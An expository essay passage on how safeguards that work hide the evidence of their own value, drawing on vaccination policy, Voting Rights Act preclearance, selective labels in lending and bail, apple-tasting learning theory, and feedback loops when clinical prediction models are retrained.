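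Measles in the United States is a more recent and slower case. The country declared the disease eliminated in 2000, meaning that no chain of infection had lasted a year. Imported cases still caused outbreaks, but most died out quickly. In 2025, the country recorded more than 2,000 cases, the most in over three decades. The largest outbreak that year began in a West Texas community with low vaccination rates and killed two children. Outbreaks continued into 2026, with hundreds of cases in South Carolina. Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025 after one chain of infection lasted more than a year.

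No American official had withdrawn the measles vaccine, but the share of kindergartners with both doses fell from about 95% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.5% in 2024–2025, as more families claimed exemptions. Few of those parents had seen measles, which may have made the vaccine seem less urgent. But measles was just as unfamiliar in towns where almost everyone vaccinated, so its rarity can't explain why some communities stopped vaccinating and others didn't. Discredited claims that the vaccine causes autism, distrust left over from the pandemic, and the beliefs of particular communities explain more of that difference. The national average also understates the danger, because an outbreak can start in a single poorly protected town.

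### Federal approval of voting rules

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. It originally covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. A covered state or county had to prove that a change had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying anyone the vote because of race. Congress intended the requirement to last five years but kept renewing it, most recently in 2006 for another 25 years.

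In *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that determined which places needed approval. Without a formula, preclearance applies almost nowhere. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion relied heavily on how much had improved. In Mississippi, the white registration rate was 63 percentage points higher than the Black rate in 1965, but by 2004 the Black rate was almost four points higher. The attorney general objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Roberts acknowledged that these gains were largely due to the Act.

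Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the majority was treating the law's success as a reason to shut it down. She compared this to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". In her view, preclearance was itself one of the current conditions that the majority wanted to consider. A state that expects federal officials to refuse a discriminatory rule has little reason to propose one, so objections could have fallen because states no longer wanted such rules or because they expected a refusal.

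Roberts replied that if deterrence could always explain good behavior, preclearance would be "effectively immune from scrutiny", however clean the record became. He was right that a clean record can't support the deterrence argument by itself, since the record could be just as clean if the protection were unnecessary. Supporters of preclearance needed some other evidence that the threat of voting discrimination remained.

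Preclearance produced a log of attempts to discriminate. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting*, a guide to the opinion, reports that the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in covered places over 22 years, or more than one a week. This is compatible with an objection rate of 0.16% because states submitted a great many changes, most of them harmless, and the larger count includes proposals that they altered or withdrew after the department asked questions. The log makes the comparison with bears a poor one, although it doesn't settle how much discrimination would have returned, since the department could have been mistaken in judging a rule discriminatory.

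Both sides also argued over whether the covered places were still worse than the rest of the country. Judge Stephen Williams, dissenting in the appeals court, had counted successful lawsuits under another part of the Act and found that the five worst uncovered jurisdictions had worse records than eight of the covered ones. We would expect these figures if the formula was out of date and picking out the wrong places, but we might also expect them if preclearance was effective. Only the covered places had preclearance, and if it was working, it would have blocked many of the rules that could have led to lawsuits there. A state with a strong tendency to discriminate could then look average.

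The majority cited the law's success, but its decision also rested on a constitutional objection. Roberts held that states are entitled to equal treatment and that a law burdening only some of them must meet a current need, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep preclearance. He also faulted Congress for collecting thousands of pages of new evidence in 2006 and then reenacting a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The decision left Congress free to write another formula based on current conditions, so preclearance might have survived the same record of improvement if the law had been better designed. Justice Clarence Thomas would have gone further and struck down preclearance itself.

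Within 24 hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would put a strict photo ID law into effect. A federal court had refused to approve that law in 2012, so preclearance had been blocking at least one rule. Federal courts later found that the law had a discriminatory effect.

Turnout after the ruling is an imperfect measure of how much harm preclearance had prevented. A campaign against a new voting rule can raise turnout among the people the rule burdens, and a district map can weaken a group's votes without lowering its turnout.

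Congress has not replaced the formula. The John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act, which would restore preclearance with new criteria, had not become law as of 2026, according to PolicyRisk. After 2013, opponents of a discriminatory rule relied mainly on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which applies nationwide and lets people sue after a rule has passed. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), six Supreme Court justices narrowed Section 2 as well. A challenge to a district map now succeeds only if the evidence supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, warns that the decision threatens to dismantle a pillar of the "Second Reconstruction", the civil rights reforms of the mid-twentieth century.

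The main reason in *Callais* was again constitutional. The majority held that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, so Congress can't use it to ban maps only because of their effects. But the majority also cited "vast social change", especially in the South, as a reason to update the test, and gave much less weight to discrimination from long ago. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that if progress has made evidence of present-day intentional discrimination hard to find, that is "cause for celebration". That may be true if the evidence is missing because the discrimination has ended. But courts that discount the older record lose one of the few indications of what states did before the law restrained them.

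The effects of *Callais* will be hard to judge from one election because states redraw most of their districts once a decade. Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports an election-law scholar's view that the November 2026 midterm results may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact without reducing its long-term consequences.

### Why smallpox vaccination could stop

Countries also ended routine vaccination against smallpox, and this time the absence of cases did mean the disease was gone. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A global commission certified its eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted this in May 1980.

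The commission relied on active searches rather than on the absence of case reports from clinics. The World Health Organization (WHO) required at least two years of searching after a region's last known case. Search teams went from house to house with pictures of smallpox patients, asked about anyone with a rash, and sent samples from suspicious cases to laboratories. WHO offered a reward to anyone who reported a real case, which gave people a reason to come forward and let WHO check whether news of a case would reach the authorities. Independent experts then visited countries and checked the work.

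These searches were informative because smallpox had no animal host and almost everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash. Survivors often had scars, so searchers could also look for outbreaks that nobody had reported. If the virus had still been spreading, two years of careful searching would probably have found it. Whooping cough is harder to rule out because adults can carry it with nothing more than a lingering cough. The bacterium was still circulating in Japan when activists announced that it had practically disappeared.

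The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, while the disease was still spreading abroad. It had not had an outbreak since 1949, and the vaccine was killing several Americans a year. Health officials weighed those deaths against the chance that a traveler would bring the virus in, and judged that they could contain an imported case by finding and vaccinating the patient's contacts. They could stop routine vaccination without believing that smallpox was gone, because their estimate of the remaining danger didn't come from the absence of American outbreaks and they could restore protection quickly if they were wrong.

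The smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related virus that people can catch from animals. Ending vaccination after eradication therefore removed a protection whose loss could not be measured by searching for smallpox. The commission knew about mpox and recommended watching it, but judged the risk too small to justify vaccinating everyone. As fewer people had immunity from smallpox vaccination, mpox became much more common in central Africa, and in 2022 it spread around the world.

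## Blocked cases whose outcomes are never known

When Japan cut back whooping cough vaccination, the disease returned, which showed what the vaccine had been preventing. Decisions about individuals seldom provide that kind of evidence. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, and a lender that refuses a borrower never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Both are in the same position as the shop that declined payments.

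Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The missing outcomes all belong to the cases the decision-maker thought most dangerous.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than its loan officers. Repayment records showed which was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because the loan was never made. Data like these can support making a rule stricter, but they provide little evidence about whether relaxing it would be safe. The lender also notices its bad loans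 more readily than its mistaken refusals, which mostly harm the applicant.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long put the problem in mathematical form in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner receives apples one at a time and either eats each one or throws it away. It finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. Eating a rotten apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes. A spam filter is in much the same position if users never open their spam folders.

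A learner that throws away every doubtful apple could repeat the same mistake forever, so it sometimes has to eat an apple that it expects to be rotten. The main result puts a limit on what this costs. Take a learner that sees the truth about every apple, and suppose it would eat at most *M*₊ rotten apples and throw away at most *M*₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues show how to convert it into a learner that sees the truth only about the apples it eats. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *Apple Tasting*, the expected number of mistakes over *T* apples is then at most

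$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner eats a random share *p* of the apples it would otherwise throw away. Over *T* apples, it eats at most *pT* extra rotten ones. Each time its rule wrongly rejects good apples, the learner throws away about 1/*p* of them before it eats one and corrects the rule, which adds about *M*₋/*p* mistakes in total. The sum of the two is smallest, at 2√(*TM*₋), when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*).

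With 10,000 apples and *M*₋ = 4, the learner should eat 2% of the apples it distrusts, and can expect up to 400 mistakes where a fully informed learner would make four. With 40,000 apples, it can expect up to 800 mistakes, which is half the rate per apple. This calculation treats eating a rotten apple and wasting a good one as equally bad. If eating a rotten apple were a hundred times as bad, the learner should taste a tenth as often, and it would take ten times as long to discover that it was throwing away good apples.

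Some problems are much easier than this. Raman and colleagues show that, when some rule in the learner's set fits the apples perfectly, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with the square root of *T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. Suppose there are endless kinds of apple and only one is rotten. The learner can eat everything until it meets that kind, so it makes only one mistake. If only one kind is good, a learner that finds out about every apple can still make just one mistake, but a learner that finds out only about the apples it eats makes a number that grows with √*T*. A safeguard that allows things by default and blocks whatever has caused harm has the easier problem, provided that the first harm is tolerable. A safeguard that blocks by default has the harder one, because it can find its errors only by making exceptions.

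The exceptions need not be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that whenever a learner that makes random choices can succeed at such a problem, one that follows a fixed procedure can too, though it still has to eat some suspect apples.

### Forgetting a danger, or never noticing its absence

Many organizations retrain their models on recent data without making any exceptions. Suppose 60 of a shop's last 100 large late-night orders were fraudulent, so the shop starts blocking such orders unless an employee recognizes the customer. The following year's data contain ten large late-night orders, all honest and from regular customers. If the data don't record that an employee recognized these customers, a model trained on these data will classify large late-night orders as safe and start accepting them from strangers. The manager in the earlier example made the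 same mistake by hand.

The opposite error is also possible. After a week of heavy fraud, the shop blocks all orders from one country. The gang responsible is soon in prison, but because the shop still accepts no orders from that country, it has no honest sales there to use as evidence against the rule.

Which error occurs depends partly on how the model scores kinds of cases that are missing from its data. If it scores them like an average accepted case, the rule loosens. If it keeps their old scores, or if the shop records every past refusal as a confirmed fraud, the rule stays whether or not it is still needed.

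An accuracy check may not reveal either problem, because the shop can run it only on accepted cases. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that such a check may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges denied bail would not have offended. They add that the accuracy documentation required by the European Union's AI Act could leave out the same people.

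### A lender that refuses people who would all repay

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can put a model as far as possible from the right one. The paper studies performative prediction, where people act on predictions and so change the outcomes being predicted, but its example works even when the population never changes.

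Every applicant in the example would repay a loan. Ninety percent of them are of a type coded *x* = −1 and the other 10% are coded *x* = 1. The lender's model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which can be anything from zero to some maximum *B*. The model gives each applicant a score of *θx* and converts it into a predicted probability of repayment:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero, meaning a predicted probability of at least 50%. Training finds the *θ* with the smallest average loss, where the loss penalizes confident wrong predictions most.

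If the lender could see what all applicants would do, the average loss would be

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

The first term comes from the larger group, whose predicted probability of repayment falls as *θ* rises. The total increases with *θ* throughout the allowed range, so training sets *θ* to 0. Everyone then has a score of zero and gets a loan.

Suppose the lender begins with any *θ* above zero. It refuses the whole larger group and sees outcomes only for the smaller one, whose members all repay. The loss on those loans, log(1 + *e*^−*θ*), falls as *θ* rises, so a single round of retraining moves *θ* to *B*, at the opposite end of the range from the correct value.

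If *B* is 5, the lender gives the people it refuses a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. Its average prediction loss on the loans it makes is about 0.007, which looks nearly perfect. Across all applicants the average is about 4.5, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. A lender that started at *θ* = 0 would see every outcome and stay there.

The model in this example is artificially crude because it cannot give both groups a high score. The proposition therefore shows how bad the error can be, and a real lender would probably do better.

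### Assuming the worst about refused applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data. For accepted applicants, training uses their actual outcomes. For each refused applicant, the lender supplies a range for the probability of repayment, and training uses approximately whichever end of the range gives the model the larger loss. The two ends are enough because the expected loss is linear in the probability.

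A lender that knows nothing about refused applicants has to use a range from 0% to 100%. In the example above, even this range brings *θ* down from *B* to about 0.11, close to the correct value of zero. But the larger group's predicted repayment probability is then about 47%, just under the cutoff, so the lender still wrongly refuses 90% of applicants.

The lender can narrow the ranges by assuming that similar people repay at similar rates. Suppose the probability of repayment can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants. If accepted applicants one unit away from a refused applicant repay 70% of the time, the refused applicant's probability must be between 55% and 85%. The proof shows that one round of this retraining produces a model within a limited distance of the one full information would have produced. That limit grows with the share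 of applicants refused and the width of their ranges. Over many rounds, the model stays within a bounded distance of the one that retraining with full information would settle on, although the proof doesn't guarantee that the lender's model itself settles.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the worst-case method in a simulated lending market based on American credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each new model changed people's credit scores, and training also penalized differences between the scores the model gave Black and white applicants. The method's loss came close to that of a model trained on every outcome, and ended closer than any alternative's. Training only on accepted applicants did much worse, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

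This was a mild test in some ways. By the end, the ranges for refused applicants averaged about 16% to 24%, so most of them were bad risks. A competing method that fills in the missing outcomes also matched the fully informed model's loss when lending decisions had larger effects on credit scores, although it settled on a model further from the fully informed one.

The main experiments also gave the worst-case method the true limit on how fast repayment rates can change between similar people. A lender can't work out this limit from accepted applicants, because two populations could behave identically among the accepted and differently among the refused. When the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got almost twice the true value. Using this estimate raised the distance from the fully informed model from 0.212 to 0.363 but barely changed the loss.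 To narrow the ranges reliably, a lender still needs expert knowledge or some loans that its own model would have refused.

### Inferring what refused people would have done

In an older practice called reject inference, lenders use accepted applicants to estimate how the refused ones would have behaved. This works if accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay at the same rate. Liu and colleagues show that, under this assumption, researchers can work out exactly how far an algorithm could trade accuracy for fairness, as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. But loan officers often notice things they don't write down. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption on consumer credit in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

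The requirement that everyone have some chance of acceptance is a problem even if the records are complete. If a lender accepts one in twenty applicants of some kind, each accepted applicant can represent twenty, as each payment did in Manapat's sample. But if a fixed cutoff excludes the whole group, no accepted applicants can represent it. A method that weights cases this way failed badly in the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, probably for this reason.

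*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also finds that standard corrections often fail even when the records include all the information behind the decisions. It proposes using cases where experts consistently make the same decision to help fill in the missing outcomes. This seems reasonable for a diagnosis that any doctor would make. It is riskier in bail or lending, where a prejudice shared by all the experts would enter the data as if it were an outcome.

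### Learning from decision-makers who disagree

Researchers can sometimes learn more when judges disagree than when they are consistent. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which tests a model by using the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict one releases 700. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 whom the model considers most dangerous. Because the remaining 700 were all released, researchers can compare their offenses with those of the strict judge's 700. The comparison works only if both judges see similar cases, and it can't show what the 100 people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail would have done.

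D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials that randomly assign cases to officers with or without AI advice. Suppose each group handles 1,000 loan applications. The officers without advice approve 700 loans, of which 50 default. Those with advice approve 750, of which 60 default, so they have made 40 more loans that were repaid. Because random assignment made the two sets of applicants similar, the officers with advice have also turned away about 40 fewer people who would have repaid. We can estimate this difference without knowing who those people were or how many good borrowers either group refused.

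Replacing the officers with the model is harder to evaluate, because the model might approve people whom every officer refused. Researchers can then only set bounds on how many errors it would make. If, out of every hundred applicants, the model would approve ten whom the officers refused, it could make anywhere from ten more errors than the officers (if all ten would default) to ten fewer (if all ten would repay). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining the outcomes from both groups in the trial.

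Bounds require very few assumptions, but they can be too wide to settle whether to relax a rule. They are still sometimes enough to improve on an existing algorithm. If that algorithm is inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are, Liu and colleagues can construct one that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair.

### Following up refused cases

People can still observe what happens in some blocked cases. Kamat studied an automated system that trades newly launched cryptocurrency tokens and rejects most of those it considers. A rejected token still has a market price, which a separate program can keep recording. The system made 2,997 rejections over about nine days, and Kamat could match slightly under half of them to later prices.

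The gaps depended on when the rejections happened. In a correction in October 2026, Kamat explained that 24% of the rejections happened before the program took its first sample. The program also kept only one record per token, so a new rejection ended the follow-up of the previous one. A comparison of the system's filters based on these data would therefore depend partly on when each filter rejected something. Even complete follow-up would show only how the price moved without the system's purchase, and that purchase might have changed the price.

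Outcomes are harder to follow up when the blocked cases are people. A refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere, perhaps on different terms, and a credit bureau's records may show whether they repaid it. A bank that declines a card payment can ask the cardholder whether they were trying to make it. But jail prevents most of the crimes a judge is trying to predict, so there is nothing to follow up.

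### Choosing which blocked payments to release

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, had to infer missing outcomes to correct a fraud filter at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Their system uses a language model to rate each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks any payment rated 4 or 5. Each week, a second language model reviews past errors and suggests rules for borderline payments, which can block some payments rated 3 or release some rated 4. An ordinary program then checks the suggested rules against known outcomes and selects which to adopt.

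Tan and colleagues had no outcomes for blocked payments rated 4, so they used completed payments rated 3 as stand-ins. If nearly all the stand-ins with certain features turned out to be honest, the system could release blocked payments with the same features. It required at least 20 completed payments, and a cautiously high estimate of their fraud rate had to be lower than the fraud rate among the payments the model normally blocked.

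The obvious weakness is that the model rated the blocked payments higher, perhaps for good reason. Tan and colleagues checked this by comparing the stand-ins with the true outcomes. Both led to the same family of release rules, but the stand-ins led to a slightly broader rule.

| Evidence used for releases | Payments blocked | Share of frauds caught, compared with a standard model | Share of fraud by value caught, compared with a standard model |
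|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins | 6.08% | +12.3 points | +11.7 points |
| True outcomes | 6.55% | +15.0 points | +14.2 points |

The test covered 16,140 payments, including 813 frauds, so relying on the stand-ins meant blocking about 76 fewer payments and missing about 22 more frauds. The system still caught more fraud than the standard model. But the true outcomes were known only because Coinbase's earlier screening had allowed these payments and the test simulated the blocks by replaying them. Payments that the earlier screening had stopped were not in the test, and they may resemble the stand-ins much less than the tested payments did.

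A rule in force leaves few new outcomes to judge it by, so the system drops a rule only if the recent evidence is clearly poor and the rule also fails a test on data from before the trial began. In the main nine-week replay, the system added eight rules and dropped two. The drawback is that a rule with strong early evidence can stay in force long after the thieves have moved on.

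## Models retrained on a world they have already changed

A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. Hospitals and public health agencies usually do find out what happened to the people they tried to protect, but the protection has changed what happened. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with influenza. In an unvaccinated population, a risk assessment shows that flu is dangerous, and widespread vaccination follows. Fewer people then catch flu, so a new model fitted to recent data estimates a low risk, and officials who take that estimate at face value may decide that vaccination is unnecessary. Pagan and colleagues call this an outcome feedback loop, because a decision changes the outcome before anyone records it.

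Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in a 2019 article that the success of clinical prediction models would undermine them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. The record now shows a high predicted risk and no event, as it would after a false alarm. The model can therefore look less accurate the more often its warnings lead to successful treatment, and the hospital may stop using it.

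The hospital may instead retrain the model on the new records. In an example from Liley and colleagues, a model finds that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take their patients off it. If the training data pair each patient's original prescriptions with what happened afterward, many patients listed as taking the drug will have had no emergency, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger. Retraining then automates the mistake of the manager who switched off the card filter, and can weaken the safeguard without anyone deciding to do so.

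### How each score depends on the last

Let *h*(*z*) be the risk that a certain kind of patient faces after doctors have seen a score of *z* and acted on it. If every model predicts perfectly and is trained only on the latest round of data, each new score equals the risk that resulted from the previous one:

$$\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$$

The starting score, *ρ*₀, is the untreated risk. Liley and colleagues assume that doctors do more for patients with higher scores and that doing more lowers the risk. This makes *h* a decreasing function, so a high score leads to a low one at the next update, and vice versa.

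Suppose 40% of these patients would have a complication without treatment, and treatment reduces the risk to 0.40(1 − 2*z*), where *z* is the model's score. A score of 0.40 prompts doctors to remove 80% of the risk, so only 8% of patients have the complication, and the retrained model gives a score of 0.08. Doctors then treat the next patients much less, and 33.6% of them have the complication. Further rounds of retraining give scores of 0.336, 0.131, 0.295 and 0.164, and the scores eventually settle near 0.22. That final score correctly predicts the risk for patients whose doctors respond to it, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by almost half.

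Theorem 1 in the paper gives conditions for this kind of settling. It assumes that treatment responds smoothly to the score and that risk responds smoothly to treatment. Exactly one score, *z*₀, then reproduces itself. If the slope of *h* at *z*₀ is steeper than −1, the scores never settle unless they start at exactly *z*₀, and they tend toward a permanent alternation between two values. The scores are certain to settle if

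$$\sqrt{k_1k_3}+\sqrt{k_2k_4}<1$$

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ limit how sharply doctors' interventions change with the score, for risk factors that the model uses and for those it doesn't. *k*₃ and *k*₄ limit how sharply the patient's risk changes with those factors. Roughly, the inequality guarantees that a small change in the score leads to an even smaller change in risk. Scores can also settle when the inequality fails, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

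In the example, the slope is −0.8 everywhere, so each update shrinks the distance from *z*₀ by a fifth. If treatment instead reduces the risk to 0.40*e*^(−10*z*), the slope at *z*₀ is about −1.2 and the scores keep alternating:

| Update | Risk after treatment is 0.40(1 − 2*z*) | Risk after treatment is 0.40*e*^(−10*z*) | Treatment only if *z* is above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
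| 1 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.372 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.363 | 0.40 |
| Eventually | 0.222 | 0.358 and 0.011 in turn | 0.40 and 0.01 in turn |

Only these two patterns are possible because applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one, so every second score keeps moving in the same direction. In the gentler example, the high scores fall and the low scores rise until they meet. With the stronger treatment, they stop before meeting.

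In the last column, doctors treat only patients who score above 0.10, and treatment cuts their risk to 0.01. The untreated risk is 0.40, so at first doctors treat everyone. The retrained model then gives a score of 0.01, and doctors treat no one. Treatment keeps stopping and restarting with each update, even if nobody misreads a report or argues for cutting costs. On average, about 20% of patients have the complication, compared with 1% if treatment had continued. This example falls outside the assumptions of Theorem 1 because treatment jumps from nothing to full strength at the cutoff, but many real safeguards have a similar cutoff.

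Training on all past data would slow the cycle. If every round has the same number of patients, the average risk in the pooled data stays above 0.10 until doctors have treated four rounds of patients, and then treatment stops for a round. In the long run, a little under a quarter of patients still go untreated. Liley and colleagues list the general effect of such pooling as an open problem.

The theorem also assumes that each round brings new patients with the same mix of risks, that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and that the disease itself doesn't change. Real scores would probably follow a less regular pattern, which would make the cycle harder to recognize.

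### A stable model and a good one

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020. As Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, explain, ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source and looks for the model with the smallest average error. With performative prediction, the source depends on the model. If *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings *θ*, and *ℓ* is its error on a single case, the model's "performative risk" is

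$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce when people act on its predictions. The model is performatively stable if retraining on those data would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. Stable and optimal models can differ because retraining treats the latest data as fixed and does not account for how a different model would have changed them.

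The example with a treated risk of 0.40(1 − 2*z*) shows the difference. Suppose we measure error by squaring the gap between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise:

| Score shown to doctors | Patients with the complication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.222 | 22.2% | 0.173 |
| 0.308 | 15.4% | 0.154 |
| 0.500 | 0% | 0.250 |

The stable score is 0.222. A score of 0.308 has the smallest possible error because it leads to extra treatment, which makes patients' outcomes easier to predict, even though the score is twice the risk they then face. Retraining would immediately lower it to 0.154. Patients do best with a score of 0.5, which has a larger error than either 0.222 or 0.308. A performatively optimal model, which predicts best, may therefore not be the best one for patients' health.

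A higher score also means more treatment, which costs money and may have side effects, so this comparison favors exaggeration. Liley and colleagues give an example in which total treatment stays the same. Half the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and the other half 73%. Repeated retraining settles on scores of 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of all patients have the bad outcome. If the model instead gave scores of 0% and 100%, doctors would use the same amount of treatment but give all of it to the high-risk half, and 42.3% would have the bad outcome. The gain is small, but it shows that the stable scores don't always make the best use of limited treatment.

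Stability still has some value. Doctors are more likely to trust a score that doesn't jump at every update, and a hospital that only wants to forecast how many beds it will need should predict outcomes with treatment included. But using that forecast to decide whether patients need the treatment is dangerous.

A model can also stay accurate while doing harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model gives similar patients no chance of survival, and nobody notices that improvements in ECMO might have saved them. In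 this case a high risk score leads to less treatment, so *h* is increasing and the record keeps confirming the original decision.

A model's accuracy after deployment is therefore an ambiguous sign of whether it helps. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), a loss of accuracy may mean that a model is helping patients. The paper also shows that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the predicted outcome. If this holds both before and after doctors see the scores, acting on the scores has not changed how often patients at any score have the outcome.

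### A better method that performs worse

Hospitals update models partly because statistical methods improve. Liley and colleagues show that a better method can still have larger errors in use. In their simulation, each patient has two risk factors, and doctors can change only one. The old method divides patients into two groups by the sum of these factors and gives everyone in a group the same score. In one sample of 100 patients, the scores were 73% and 20%. The new method is logistic regression, which has exactly the right form for the untreated risk in this simulation.

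Without treatment, the new method has an average error of 0.056, compared with 0.124 for the old one. But the hospital has to train the new model on data from a period when doctors were acting on the old scores. The simulated doctors lower the changeable risk factor in the high-scoring group and let it rise in the low-scoring group, as if moving a fixed amount of care from one to the other. When the two groups' scores are 73% and 20%, patients just above the dividing line end up with a risk of about 20%, and those just below it about 86%. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve and can't reproduce that jump. Its average error rises to 0.197, or to 0.215 when measured against the untreated risk.

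A hospital that compared the old model's original error of 0.124 with the new model's 0.197 might reject the better method. Liley and colleagues recommend training both methods on the same recent data before comparing them, which helps distinguish flaws in the method from the effect of treatment. The simulation is an extreme case, since few hospitals would withdraw so much care from patients just below a cutoff.

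### How large the effect is in hospitals

The most detailed estimates come from simulations on real patient records. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. To study a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, they divided one hospital's records into ten periods. They trained the model on one period, then changed some of the correctly predicted deaths in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

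When doctors prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining lowered the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors who don't trigger an alarm) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from about 560 to 730. Most of the decline came in the first one or two updates, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

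Prevented deaths may not account for all of this decline. The simulation also changed 1% of the correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglect after seeing a reassuring score. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths in most intensive care units, so even 1% of them could add many misleading records. Average specificity over all the updates fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Preventing ten times as many deaths made the drop much less than ten times as large, so effects such as neglect could plausibly explain part of it.

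A safeguard can also spoil the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a separate model to predict death using records from the period when the kidney model was in use. Of 1,074 deaths in those records, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When the kidney model prevented 18 of these deaths, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and when it prevented 185, specificity fell to 0.54. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that, in the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, and 8% to 15% when another model had altered the records.

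Measurements from working systems are harder to interpret. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems that nobody retrained during the study. None reliably kept the performance it had shown in testing before deployment. Their calibration drifted, often before any detectable change in how well they separated high-risk from low-risk patients. The declines were more closely associated with changes in hospital routines, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. The study didn't isolate the effect of doctors acting on the predictions.

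The AUROC of a tool that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients fell from 0.80 in testing to 0.76 in use, according to *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*. Patients also made fewer emergency visits than in the training data, as we would expect if the tool was helping. But its predictions stayed well calibrated. If doctors had been preventing many of the predicted visits, high-scoring patients should have made fewer visits than the tool predicted. The tool's success therefore probably explains little of the fall in AUROC.

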